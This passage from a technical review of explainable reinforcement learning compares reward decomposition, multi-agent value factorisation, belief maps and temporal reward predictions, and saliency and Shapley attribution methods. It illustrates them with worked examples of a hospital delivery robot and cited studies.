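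Laroche and colleagues observed this in a maze game with 75 possible fruit locations and two ghosts. With γ at 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering γ to 0.4 made the agent nearly optimal, but at a low γ it gives little weight to distant fruit, and it did worse when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

The HRA agent that Juozapaitis and colleagues trained got stuck in a similar way. In a grid containing cliffs, gold and treasure, it reached the cell directly below the treasure and then pushed against a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode. Any other move kept it going, and the gold part added to that move's value the value of a later trip to the gold, which the agent never made. The grid was small enough to compute the exact value of each part under the agent's own policy, and HRA's parts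 stayed far from these values.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recommend reward decomposition because it faithfully represents how the agent decides, yet they train their agents with HRA's separate updates. The parts do determine the agents' decisions, since the agents choose the action whose parts have the largest sum. But the parts can be badly wrong as forecasts, and a bar chart of "expected reward" makes it easy to read them that way. User studies may not expose this problem. The charts helped Septon and colleagues' participants identify agents' priorities, a task that doesn't require accurate forecasts.

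### Updating every part on the whole agent's action

The remedy is to use the same next action in every part's update, namely the one that the whole agent prefers:

a⁺ = the action with the largest Σ Q_c(s′,a)

Adding up the targets of all the parts then gives r + γ max Q(s′,a), the ordinary Q-learning target, so splitting the value doesn't change how the total is learned. Juozapaitis and colleagues call this method decomposed reward Q-learning. They proved that, with a table of values and enough exploration, each part also converges to its correct value under the optimal policy, whereas the standard Q-learning proof covers only the total. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), a later system called RD² uses the same rule for the next action.

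The junction with two destinations shows how much the assumed next action matters. Making a delivery immediately is worth 1 under every rule. The values of waiting, with γ at 0.9 and the robot preferring the pharmacy when the two destinations tie, are:

| Next action assumed in the updates | Pharmacy part | Laboratory part | Total for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part's own best action | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
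| A random action | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| The robot's action, with 10% exploration | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| The robot's best action | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Van Seijen and colleagues also tried assuming that the agent acts at random. The parts then add up exactly to the value of an agent that does so, so checking the sum would not reveal a problem. In the maze game, Laroche and colleagues found that an agent trained this way often failed to collect the last fruits because it stayed too far from the ghosts. A ghost a few steps away is much more dangerous to an agent that moves at random than to one that can step aside.

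SARSA's parts describe the robot as it behaves while exploring. In the table this adds only 0.03 for the laboratory, but exploration can inflate penalties much more. Suppose a wrong turn at one point on the ramp would cause 20 points of damage, and the exploring robot makes that turn 5% of the time. The damage value there then includes a loss of 1 that disappears when exploration ends. The "paranoia" in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* arose this way. The agent expected penalties that came from exploration, since once trained it seemed never to attack friendly units unless it had no other option. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that reducing exploration doesn't solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects.

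Even the corrected parts depend on how the robot breaks ties. If it preferred the laboratory, the last row would be 0 and 0.90. So when two plans are almost equally good, a tiny change in the totals can switch the robot's plan and produce a completely different explanation.

The remedy also gives up some of HRA's advantage, because HRA's parts were easy to learn when each received only limited information. Laroche and colleagues proved that the remedy leads to the optimal policy if every part receives the full state. This guarantee no longer applies if the pharmacy part receives only the robot's position and the pharmacy parcel, because it cannot predict when the robot will head for the laboratory instead. The remedy worked well in the maze game despite such restrictions, but neither proof covers large neural networks, where errors in different parts can also cancel in the total.

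### Splitting the values that train a policy

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to agents with a separate policy network, including soft actor-critic. The critic outputs one value per reward type, and training moves the policy toward actions whose values add up to a high total. The bonus for unpredictability has its own value, so readers can distinguish it from expected reward.

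Another version of HRA's problem arose when soft actor-critic's value estimate was split into parts. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counteract overestimation. Taking the lower estimate separately for each part can mix estimates from different critics, and the resulting agents performed worse than ordinary soft actor-critic. Taking all the parts from whichever critic had the lower total worked better.

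MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each part's *influence*, which is how much the next change to the policy's action would differ without that part. A simple version for the delivery robot is to remove one type of reward at a time and compare the routes again. Without damage, the ramp scores higher, 7 to 3. Without energy, the routes tie at 5. Without delivery, the corridor scores higher, −2 to −4, so delivery is the only type whose removal reverses the choice. A type can also have a large value but no influence. If the robot earned 50 points for finishing its shift by either route, that would be the largest of its values, but removing it would leave the difference between the routes unchanged.

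In a simulation of a two-legged walker, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling, except when the walker was about to fall into a pit or when an obstacle had stopped it. Early in training the penalty had more influence, and walkers often stood still. The researchers suspected that the penalty was discouraging exploration, so they started it near zero and raised it gradually. The walkers then made more progress early on. This is better evidence of a cause than the influence scores alone, because the researchers changed the penalty and the behavior changed with it.

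Removing a part from the learned values does not show how an agent trained without that reward would behave. The remaining values still depend on the old policy's later actions, which retraining would change. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that the parts are less closely tied to decisions when a method trains its policy on observed returns. This objection would apply to a PPO critic whether or not its value is split.

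### How the choice of types shapes the explanation

A reward function can be split in infinitely many ways, as van Seijen and colleagues note. If the hospital counted damage and energy together as "running costs", the ramp would have an advantage of 3 on delivery and a disadvantage of 2 on running costs. Delivery alone would then be a sufficient explanation. The robot, its total values and its choice would be unchanged, but energy, previously a necessary reason for taking the ramp, would now be part of the case against it.

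A designer could also split the value in a stranger way, by adding 10 points to delivery and subtracting 10 from energy every time the robot takes the ramp. The differences would become +13 for delivery, −3 for damage and −9 for energy, which still add up to 1. Energy would now look like the main reason not to take the ramp. No test of the robot's behavior or its total value could show that this split is worse than the original.

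The meaning of each type therefore has to come from outside the agent. In Erwig and colleagues' system, the programmer labels each reward in the code. This works well when each label corresponds to something people can measure separately, such as repair bills or battery use. Multi-objective reward models, which give a language model's answer several named scores, also depend on their designers' labels.

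An algorithm can also search for a split, but it needs a rule for choosing among the possibilities. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) looks for a way to split the reward so that an agent pursuing one part does not collect another. The pharmacy and laboratory deliveries would fit this rule well, but delivery and energy would not, because every delivery uses energy. Such a rule makes the choice less arbitrary, but someone still has to work out what each learned part stands for.

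### Splitting the reward after training

All of these methods build the split into training, but *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds it afterwards. It uses several copies of a language model to answer questions about a trained agent. When a user asks what the agent is trying to achieve, one copy rewrites the reward function's Python code to return separate, named parts. If the new code fails to run, another copy suggests corrections. The system then simulates the trained policy from the current state, records the reward of each type at each step, and has the language model describe the result.

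Kim and colleagues tried this on a standard control problem in which two pumps feed four connected water tanks and the agent must keep the lower two at target levels. The reward penalizes each lower tank's squared distance from its target, as well as abrupt changes to the pumps, so it splits naturally into three parts. They queried the system about one moment when the targets had just changed. Its explanation was that the agent was mainly correcting the second tank, accepting some penalty for pump changes, and would then bring both tanks to their targets.

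The method needs no retraining and works even for agents without a Q-function, but it replaces the agent's estimates with simulated outcomes. The water-tank agent was trained with soft actor-critic, and its critic might have badly misjudged the second tank without the answer showing it. The simulation can show what the policy's actions lead to, but the claim that the agent acted to correct the second tank is an inference from those results.

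The simulation also follows an earlier method in generating only the most probable future. This probably matters little for water tanks, which respond predictably. On the icy ramp, nine trips in ten end safely, so the most probable future contains no fall, and the explanation would omit the damage from falls. Averaging many simulated trips would include it. The rewritten code also needs checking, because Kim and colleagues measured how often the system failed to write alternative control policies correctly but did not report a similar test for rewritten rewards. An easy partial check is to confirm that the new parts add up to the original reward at every step, although this would not catch a part with a misleading name.

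### Dividing a team's value

Now suppose two hospital robots, A and B, share a single reward for what they achieve together. Each sees only its own surroundings and must choose its own action. We can train a joint value Q(a,b) for every pair of actions in simulation, but afterwards each robot needs individual values to act on.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced a method, VDN, that approximates the joint value by a sum:

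Q(a,b) ≈ Q_A(a) + Q_B(b)

Each robot then takes the action with its own highest value, and together these actions maximize the sum. The formula resembles reward decomposition, but the learners that Russell and Zimdars combined each had their own reward, which determined what their values should be. VDN has only the team's reward and learns each robot's share of the value during training.

*QMIX* (2018) loosens the requirement by letting the joint value be any function of the individual values that never decreases when one of them rises. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, write this *monotonicity* condition as ∂Q/∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every team member i. Each robot can still choose its action on its own, because raising its individual value never lowers the team's.

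The extra freedom can change what the team does. In a game from the QMIX paper, one agent first chooses which of two payoff tables the pair will play. VDN obtained a reward of 7 and QMIX obtained 8. To see how this can happen, suppose one table always gives a reward of 7, while the other gives 8 if both agents choose action 2, 1 if they choose differently and 0 if both choose action 1. If training samples all four combinations equally often, the closest sum of per-agent values gives the best combination a value of 6.5, so VDN picks the table that always gives 7. QMIX can represent the payoffs exactly.

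### Payoffs that neither method can represent

QMIX has limits as well. *QR-MIX* (2020) gives the following payoffs, which can stand for two robots beside a heavy crate:

| | B lifts | B waits | B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifts | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| A waits | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| A leaves | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Lifting together is best, and lifting alone is very bad. No sum can reproduce this. In any sum, the values for "both lift" and "both wait" must add up to the same number as the values for "only A lifts" and "only B lifts", because both pairs contain the same four individual values, but here the totals are 12 and −24. If training samples all nine combinations equally often, the closest sum is −4 everywhere, because every row and every column averages −4. Neither robot then has any reason to prefer one action to another.

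Monotonic mixing fails because A's best action depends on B's: A should lift if B lifts and wait if B waits. But if A's individual value is higher for lifting than for waiting, QMIX's joint value can't be lower when A lifts than when A waits, whatever B does. Either ranking of A's two actions therefore contradicts part of the table.

Individual values can still lead both robots to lift, as long as nobody expects them to reproduce the whole table. Son and colleagues train a separate network for the joint value and require the individual values only to agree with it about the best joint action. When the robots can see everything, their condition simplifies to

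Q_A(a) + Q_B(b) = Q(a,b) for the best joint action

Q_A(a) + Q_B(b) ≥ Q(a,b) for every other joint action

For the crate, each robot can have a value of 6 for lifting and 0 for anything else, so both lift. These values determine the robots' actions, and swapping a robot's values for lifting and waiting would change what it does. But they are poor forecasts, because they add up to 6 when one robot lifts alone, and the team actually loses 12 in that case.

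### Why the shares are not unique

Other values satisfy the same condition as the two sixes, so the sixes don't establish that the robots deserve equal credit for the lift. Robot A could have 10 for lifting and 5 for its other actions, while B has 2 for lifting and −5 for the rest. The team would do the same thing, but A would appear to contribute five times as much as B. Son and colleagues point out that adding a constant to one robot's values, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes which of its actions is best.

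VDN's shares are somewhat better defined, because they have to add up to an estimate of the team's value. Even so, adding 10 to all of A's values and subtracting 10 from all of B's leaves every sum the same. This shift changes how A's credit compares with B's, though not how A's actions compare with each other. Splitting by reward type avoids the problem because each type has its own stream of rewards, and an evaluator can check the type's value against that stream.

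Chance can also affect what the team learns. *QTRAN++* (2020) describes a game with two equally likely states that the agents can't tell apart. VDN chose the best available actions without learning the correct values. QMIX sometimes learned a worse policy because its mixing network tended to ignore one state. Which state it ignored depended on the network's initial values.

Shapley values are a principled way to divide a team's value among its members. A member's Shapley value is its marginal contribution, the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. Suppose that A alone could earn 4 by carrying small boxes, B alone could earn nothing, and together they earn 12. A adds 4 if it joins first and 12 if it joins second, so its share is the average, 8. B adds nothing if it joins first and 8 if it joins second, so its share is 4. SHAQ, a team-learning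 algorithm from 2022, applies this idea to Q-learning by defining each member's action value through its marginal contributions to different groups of teammates.

This makes the shares unique only once someone has specified what a smaller team could earn. For example, if "A alone" means that B is in another building, A earns 4. If it means that B is parked in the doorway, blocking A from carrying its boxes through, A earns nothing and the shares become 6 and 6.

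## Splitting a value by future states and times

A value for each type of reward shows what the delivery robot stands to gain or lose on the ramp, but not where the robot will be when that happens, or how soon. Each of these values, like the total, is still an average over many possible futures. Researchers have proposed several methods that predict these futures separately. In some, the agent uses the extra predictions to choose its actions, while in others the predictions are only reported alongside its values.

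### Two routes with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield prove their theorem about Q-values with a small decision chain. The agent starts in state s₀ and moves up to s₁ or down to s₂, then moves up or down once more. Only the last move earns a reward, and there is no discounting:

| Route | Reward |
|---|---|
| Up, then up | 2 |
| Up, then down | 1 |
| Down, then up | 1 |
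| Down, then down | 2 |

An agent that chooses its last move well gets 2 whichever way it starts, so Q(s₀,up) and Q(s₀,down) are both 2. Two agents with identical Q-values can take opposite routes if they break the tie differently. The value of s₀ therefore doesn't show which route an agent will take, and a program trained to predict behavior from Q-values couldn't tell either.

The paper concludes that no post-hoc method can recover an agent's expected future, but its proof shows only that values alone don't determine the expected route when optimal policies tie. Someone who also knows how the agent breaks ties and where each action leads can work out the route, for example by running the policy in a simulator. However, what the policy does in the simulator may differ from the experience that produced the agent's values.

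### Counting future visits

The paper's remedy is to record the expected future while the agent is learning. A *belief map* H(s,a) has an entry for every state-action pair. Each entry estimates how often the agent will pass through that pair after taking action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates Q(s,a), the algorithm also updates the map:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α ( 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a⁺) − H(s,a) )

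Here 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 at the current pair and 0 everywhere else, and a⁺ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The rule is the same as for Q-learning, with a count of visits in place of the reward.

Suppose the robot's trip ends either at the top of the ramp, for 12 points, or on its side, for −8. With γ at 0.5, the ramp's map contains 1 for the move, 0.45 for the top and 0.05 for the fall. Multiplying each entry by its reward and adding the results gives −1 + 0.45 × 12 + 0.05 × (−8) = 4. The dry ramp, which always leads to a reward of 10, has the same Q-value, but its map contains 1 for the move, 0.5 for the 10-point outcome and no entry for a fall.

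The belief map is closely related to the *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. The successor representation records the expected discounted visits to each state under a given policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates it with a maze. From one starting point, the expected visits to a neighboring state fall from 5.97 under a random policy to 1.0 under the best policy, while visits to a more distant state on the way to the goal rise from 0.16 to 0.66. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a version that counts state-action pairs, as H does. H differs because it learns from the same samples as Q, with the same step size and the same assumed next action, so it can match the agent's current Q-values even when those values are wrong.

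### Why the map and the values agree

Let R be a map of the reward for every state-action pair, and let H(s,a)·R be the sum of each entry of H(s,a) times its reward. The map is consistent with the values if

H(s,a)·R = Q(s,a)

for every state and action. Yau and colleagues prove by induction that this holds throughout training if H and Q both start at zero. At the start, both sides are zero. If the condition holds before an update, then afterwards

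new H(s,a)·R = (1 − α) H(s,a)·R + α ( 1(s,a)·R + γ H(s′,a⁺)·R )

= (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α ( r + γ Q(s′,a⁺) )

= new Q(s,a)

The second line follows from the first by using the old consistency twice and replacing 1(s,a)·R with the reward r. That replacement requires the reward to depend only on the state and action. In blackjack, the reward also depends on the cards, so the researchers added separate states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing.

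The starting values matter because the update rule passes on any initial disagreement. If D is the gap between Q and H·R, subtracting one update from the other gives

D(s,a) ← (1 − α) D(s,a) + αγ D(s′,a⁺)

If the gap starts at zero, it stays at zero. But designers sometimes start Q-values high to encourage exploration. If Q starts at 5 and H at zero, the gap starts at 5, and for an action that ends the episode, it is still 1.74 after ten updates with α at 0.1. Any starting point where the two sides agree would preserve the guarantee, and zero is the simplest.

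Deep networks start with random weights, so their values and maps don't match at the beginning of training. The induction step also fails. Training a network on one state changes its outputs for other states, and these changes differ between the value network and the map network. Each network can still learn a good approximation. In a taxi game, the maps for a DQN were fuzzier than those for a table-based agent but showed similar intentions.

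The map's size is another obstacle. A pole-balancing task with 162 states and two actions has 324 Q-values and 104,976 map entries. No table can list every state in a continuous space, but a method can count visits to regions instead, as the successor measure in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (2025) does. Yau and colleagues suggest counting visits to concepts that people recognize, such as a pinned piece in chess.

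### When the expected future is wrong

Belief maps are most useful when an agent's experience was misleading. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent well and another on a small, fixed store of past experience (a replay buffer). They then compared each agent's belief map with a forward simulation of its play, starting from a hand of 7 against a dealer's 5. The map of the agent trained on the small buffer overstated the chance of going bust after taking another card, and that agent stopped taking cards early.

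The belief map explains this choice because the Q-values that the agent compared came from the buffer. For example, hitting on 12 goes bust on four of the 13 card ranks, or about 31% of the time. If the buffer contains ten hits on 12 and six went bust, the agent learns from a bust rate of 60%. A simulation that deals from a real deck will show a rate of about 31%, which makes sticking look strange. The simulation better predicts what would happen if the agent hit, but it leaves out the agent's reason for sticking.

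The agent chooses by comparing Q-values and does not use the map H, so overwriting the map's entry for going bust would not change its choice. The explanation is faithful because the Q-values determine the action and the map shows exactly what makes up those values. The map is less reliable in a deep network, where it might include an expectation that did not contribute to the agent's Q-values.

A mismatch between map and simulation can have causes other than bad training data. In the pole-balancing task, the simulation followed a single path while the map spread over many states. According to the researchers, this happened because the agent can't distinguish starting positions that fall into the same bin, even though they lead to different futures.

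Subtracting one action's map from another's shows how their expected futures differ. In the taxi game, this revealed two different but equally good routes, as in the decision chain. It also showed that a rejected action would have left the taxi stuck.

### Grouping the next states

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Based on Q-Value Decomposition by Expected State Transitions* (Tsuchiya, Mori and Egi) lets users sort the possible next states into a few sets and trains a *state-wise critic* for each set. A user who wants to know about falls therefore doesn't need a count for every location in the hospital. Each critic learns only from transitions into its own set, with the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), where Q is the agent's own critic. If the critic for falls used its own estimates in the target instead, its values would be computed as if every later move also ended in a fall.

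For the ramp, the critic for safe climbs learns −1 + 0.5 × 12 = 5 and the critic for falls learns −1 + 0.5 × (−8) = −5. Weighting the two values by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5) = 4, the original value. The explanation needs to include the probabilities, since a reader who saw only 5 and −5 would think the gamble was even.

Tsuchiya and colleagues tested the method on an agent that allocates power-supply vehicles to three areas before an accident causes outages. They covered the 125,240 possible combinations of damage with four critics, one for each type of accident. The agent sent 15 vehicles to each area. Sending 20, 15 and 10 instead would have fully covered the first type of accident, but the critics showed larger losses from accidents affecting the third area. The average of the critics differed from the agent's value by only 3.5%. Training took about five times as long,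 because each critic took roughly as long to train as the agent.

State-wise critics can be trained after the agent without contradicting the theorem about Q-values, because they also use stored transitions, which show where actions led. Their main limitation is that they split a value only by what happens at the next step. For example, we can't tell whether the value of 5 from the critic for safe climbs includes a collision ten steps later. The agent in this experiment also had a separate policy network, so the critics explain the values that trained its policy. They explain the agent's choices only if the policy agrees with those values.

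### When rewards arrive

Another way to split a value is by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ at 0.95, the two Q-values are close, but the discounted rewards behind them are not:

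| Direction | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The drone goes down only because the coins arrive sooner. *Temporal Reward Decomposition* (TRD) trains the value network to output such a list, with a separate prediction for each of the next N rewards and a final number for all later rewards. The first number's training target is the reward that arrives. The target for each number between the first and the last is γ times the preceding number in the next state's list, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. The final number's target is γ times the sum of the last two numbers in that list.

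Each number has to be trained separately. When Towers and colleagues added up the list and trained only the total, the network did not learn the right numbers, because any list with the correct total would have met the training objective, just as many different splits by reward type add up to the same value. For distant rewards, they can also predict several steps as one group, which keeps the list short but makes the timing less precise.

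Existing Atari agents were converted by training new ones to imitate them, first on the old agents' stored experience and then in the games. This took about seven hours per run on one graphics processor, and the new agents trained at 248 steps per second, compared with 274 for ordinary DQNs. With 25 separate rewards, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games, including 399 against 386.9 in Breakout. Their total Q-values were also close to the originals', but this doesn't show that the individual predictions are accurate, because their errors could cancel in the sum.

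A TRD agent adds up its list of predicted rewards for each action and takes the action with the highest total, so changing one prediction can change its choice. The list therefore faithfully explains the converted agent's action. It is weaker evidence about the original agent, whose network never computed such a list. The two agents' totals could be similar even if they reflect different future rewards.

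In Space Invaders, a converted agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. Its predictions for the nearest rewards were concentrated on single steps, while those for later rewards were spread over several, as one would expect from growing uncertainty about timing. In the submarine game Seaquest, the predicted reward was at first higher for firing than for waiting, then lower by the same amount, and then the same for both. The agent apparently expected the same reward either way, only slightly later if it waited.

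### When events happen

A list of expected rewards leaves out the events that produce them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) predicts the expected outcome of an action at each future step. The outcome can be a reward or any event the user specifies. For an event, the prediction is the probability that it happens at that step. If every event has a fixed reward, multiplying each probability by its event's reward, discounting the results and adding them up gives the Q-value.

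The method learns the expected total discounted reward over one step, two steps, and so on. Subtracting each total from the next and undoing the discount gives the expected reward at a single step. The method can learn from exploratory behavior, so it also covers actions that the agent's policy would not select. Unlike TRD, it has no final term for the rewards beyond its horizon of H steps. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, the missing part can be as large as γ^H/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.95 and a horizon of 40 steps, that is about 2.6, compared with a largest possible value of 20.

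Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a taxi that uses a unit of fuel per move and loses a tenth of its moves to traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would probably pick up its passenger in steps 4 to 5 and finish in steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, it would refuel first and pick up the passenger no earlier than step 18. In another state, the policy's preferred move had about a 0.5 probability of leaving the taxi out of fuel at step 6, but the alternative was about as risky and took longer. A single Q-value would not have shown this risk or why the policy still preferred the move.

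Because the game is small, the researchers could compute the exact probabilities and compare the predictions with them. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they concluded that the explanations were reliable. But the largest errors ranged, depending on the event, from 0.12 to 0.28 for actions the policy chose and from 0.21 to 0.78 for actions it rejected. A comparison with a rejected action could therefore be badly wrong in an occasional state, even though most are accurate. The taxi also chose its moves without using these predictions, so they show what its policy leads to but not whether its own Q-values reflected the same future.

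### Choosing by the predicted future

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, close this gap by making the agent compute its Q-values from predictions that people can read. Designers choose features such as fuel use or damage to a base. The agent learns Q_F(s,a), the expected discounted sum of each feature under its own policy, and a second network C turns these sums into a value:

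Q(s,a) = C( Q_F(s,a) )

The agent takes the action with the highest result, so a changed prediction can change the action. The features need not be parts of the reward.

C can be any smooth function, so the value may not be a sum of its inputs. Suppose the robot predicts how many parcels it will deliver and how punctual it will be, and C multiplies the two. The ramp has predictions of 2 and 2, for a value of 4, and the corridor has 3 and 1, for a value of 3. Lin and colleagues move in a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's, and average C's sensitivity to each feature along the way. In this example, the averages are 1.5 for parcels and 2.5 for punctuality. Relative to the corridor, delivering one fewer parcel lowers the ramp's value by 1.5 and being more punctual raises it by 2.5, for a net difference of 1.

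They call an explanation sound if its contributions add up to the difference in value. More than one set of contributions can meet this condition. Changing the number of parcels first and then the punctuality, for example, would give −1 and +2, which also add up to 1. The straight line is a reasonable convention, but the agent's computation doesn't determine that choice.

Although the agents had to base their decisions on readable predictions, they did as well as ordinary DQNs in pole balancing and a simulated spacecraft landing. In a strategy game built on StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game, while a DQN with the same bottleneck but no training on the features consistently failed to learn. Simulations showed that the feature predictions had small errors by the end of training. The researchers also proved that a table-based version finds the best policy, provided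 the features distinguish all situations whose values differ.

The explanations also faithfully showed the reasons behind bad decisions. Near the right edge of its track, the pole-balancing agent pushed left, mainly because of its position. In the mirror image of that state, near the left edge, it should have pushed right, but it pushed left again and would have run off the track. The pole's angle had the most weight in that explanation, which suggests that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was. In the strategy game, an agent lost a base because it expected too much from a later attack elsewhere. It had trained against an opponent that never punished this mistake.

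### Whether people understand the agent better

*Experiential Explanations* translate predictions into sentences for people without technical training. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, train an *influence predictor* U_c for each source of reward c, using the target

|r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

When a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the system simulates both routes and compares the average influences along them. It might report that one route passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and that the other "feels safer".

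Influence here is closer to proximity than to expected loss, though this wording is easy to misread as a forecast. Taking the absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, and taking the maximum amounts to assuming that the agent will head straight for it. With γ at 0.5, a penalty of 1 that arrives on the third step has an influence of 0.25, even if the policy would never go there and the expected penalty is zero.

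The predictors are also separate from the policy. In a small grid world, their combined outputs picked the agent's action 72% of the time, and a classifier trained on the outputs reached 76%. Agreement was higher where an influence was strong. In a larger crafting game, the combined predictions differed from the agent's own values by an average of 3.13%. These figures measure how well the predictors imitate the agent, and a surrogate could score equally well.

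Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested the grid-world explanations with 81 people, who watched the agent take one route and then predicted its next two choices:

| Explanation | Both predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 66.7% |
| Heatmap of values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. With about 20 people in each group, the lead over Q-values was four participants. The experiential explanations also named the dangerous objects, which participants otherwise had to work out. A warning that blue squares carry a penalty might have helped just as much, without any influence predictors.

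A test of TRD was less encouraging. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents to pursue four different goals and asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. With descriptions and charts of the next 40 expected rewards, participants were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from an agent trained to lose lives, the only one with negative expected rewards. With videos of similar moments from the agents' training, participants were right 53% of the time.

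Some participants found the explanations confusing, and developers who are used to thinking about rewards might do better with TRD. But participants' impressions didn't reliably reflect which explanations worked. They rated their understanding of a plain description of the agent's next action at 3.50 out of 5, close to the 3.56 they gave the videos, yet they identified the goal from those descriptions only 28.7% of the time.

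## Which inputs a value estimate depends on

Even someone who knows what future an agent expects may not know what it is responding to in the present. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors report two things at the junction: whether the ice on the ramp is light or heavy, and whether the parcel is urgent or routine. The robot slips on one climb in ten when the ice is light and on three in ten when it is heavy. An urgent parcel adds 2 points to the value of either route. Today the ice is light and the parcel is urgent, which gives the familiar values of 4 and 3:

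| Ice | Parcel | Ramp | Corridor | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Urgent | 4 | 3 | Ramp |
| Light | Routine | 2 | 1 | Ramp |
| Heavy | Urgent | 2 | 3 | Corridor |
| Heavy | Routine | 0 | 1 | Corridor |

We can find out what the 4 depends on by changing one input at a time. Switching the parcel to routine lowers the ramp's value by 2, and so does switching the ice to heavy. By this measure the two inputs are equally important, but only the ice affects the robot's route. The parcel changes the values of both routes by the same amount, so it never changes which one is larger. An input can therefore have a large effect on a value without affecting behavior, even when the robot chooses by comparing values.

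### Gradients and perturbations

*Perturbation* means changing an input and rerunning the critic. A *gradient* takes less computation and measures how steeply the value changes as an input changes slightly. If the robot has an urgent parcel and slips with probability p, the ramp is worth 5 − 10p, so the gradient is −10 and each extra percentage point of risk lowers the ramp's value by 0.1. The gradient isn't enough to predict that the robot will switch routes once p passes 0.2, because that also depends on the corridor's value.

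When the input is an image, researchers usually display the results as a *saliency map*, which highlights the regions that affect the output most. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) makes these maps for actor-critic agents by blurring one small region at a time. An analyst can then measure the change in the action probabilities separately from the change in the value. A Q-network doesn't separate the two this way, because each of its outputs combines the value of being in the state with the value of taking the action there (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021, *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*).

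Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two inside the network. One branch outputs a number V for the state and the other outputs a number A for each action, and the network combines them as

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − average of A(s,a′) over all actions

In the racing game Enduro, gradients showed that V depended on the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, and on the displayed score. A depended on the image mainly when a car was immediately ahead. Since V is the same for every action, deleting the V branch after training would not change any of the agent's choices. A map of V would therefore highlight the horizon and the score even when neither affected the steering.

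*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in chess. In one position, the program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move by about the same amount, so earlier methods marked White's queen as important. The paper's method, SARFA, first converts the Q-values into relative scores, using the soft actor-critic formula with α set to 1. It then measures how far the chosen action's score falls when a feature changes. At the junction, the ramp scores 0.73 with either parcel, so SARFA assigns the parcel no importance. Heavy ice lowers the ramp's score to 0.27.

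SARFA also discounts features that change how the other actions compare with one another, which can hide real reasons for the agent's choice. Suppose the robot could also take an elevator, which would be worth 6 but is worth −10 today because a cart is blocking it. Without the cart, the robot would take the elevator, so the cart is part of the reason it took the ramp. SARFA's formula gives the cart an importance of only 0.14, compared with 0.63 for the ice, because removing the cart greatly changes how the elevator compares with the corridor.

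In a study with 40 chess players, participants solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, 57% with no map, and 41% and 25% with maps from two earlier methods. Highlighting irrelevant pieces apparently made the puzzles harder to solve. SARFA's success is weaker evidence that its maps are faithful, because a map that highlights the right pieces is a useful hint regardless of how Stockfish found the move.

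### Shapley values for behavior, outcomes and predictions

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that back each other up. If the robot has two ice sensors and either is enough, disabling one changes nothing, and both look unimportant. Shapley values avoid this by averaging an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could become known, just as they average over the orders in which a team could assemble. The share of input i is

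φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(C and i) − v(C) )

Here n is the number of inputs, C runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, |C| is the size of that set, and v(C) is the quantity of interest when only the inputs in C are known. With two inputs, both weights are ½.

The result depends on what v measures. Beechey and colleagues define three versions of v in their framework, SVERL. For *predictions*, v is the return an observer would forecast from the known inputs. For *behavior*, it is the probability that the agent takes the action. For *outcomes*, it is the return the agent would get if it had to act on the known inputs in this state and had full information everywhere else.

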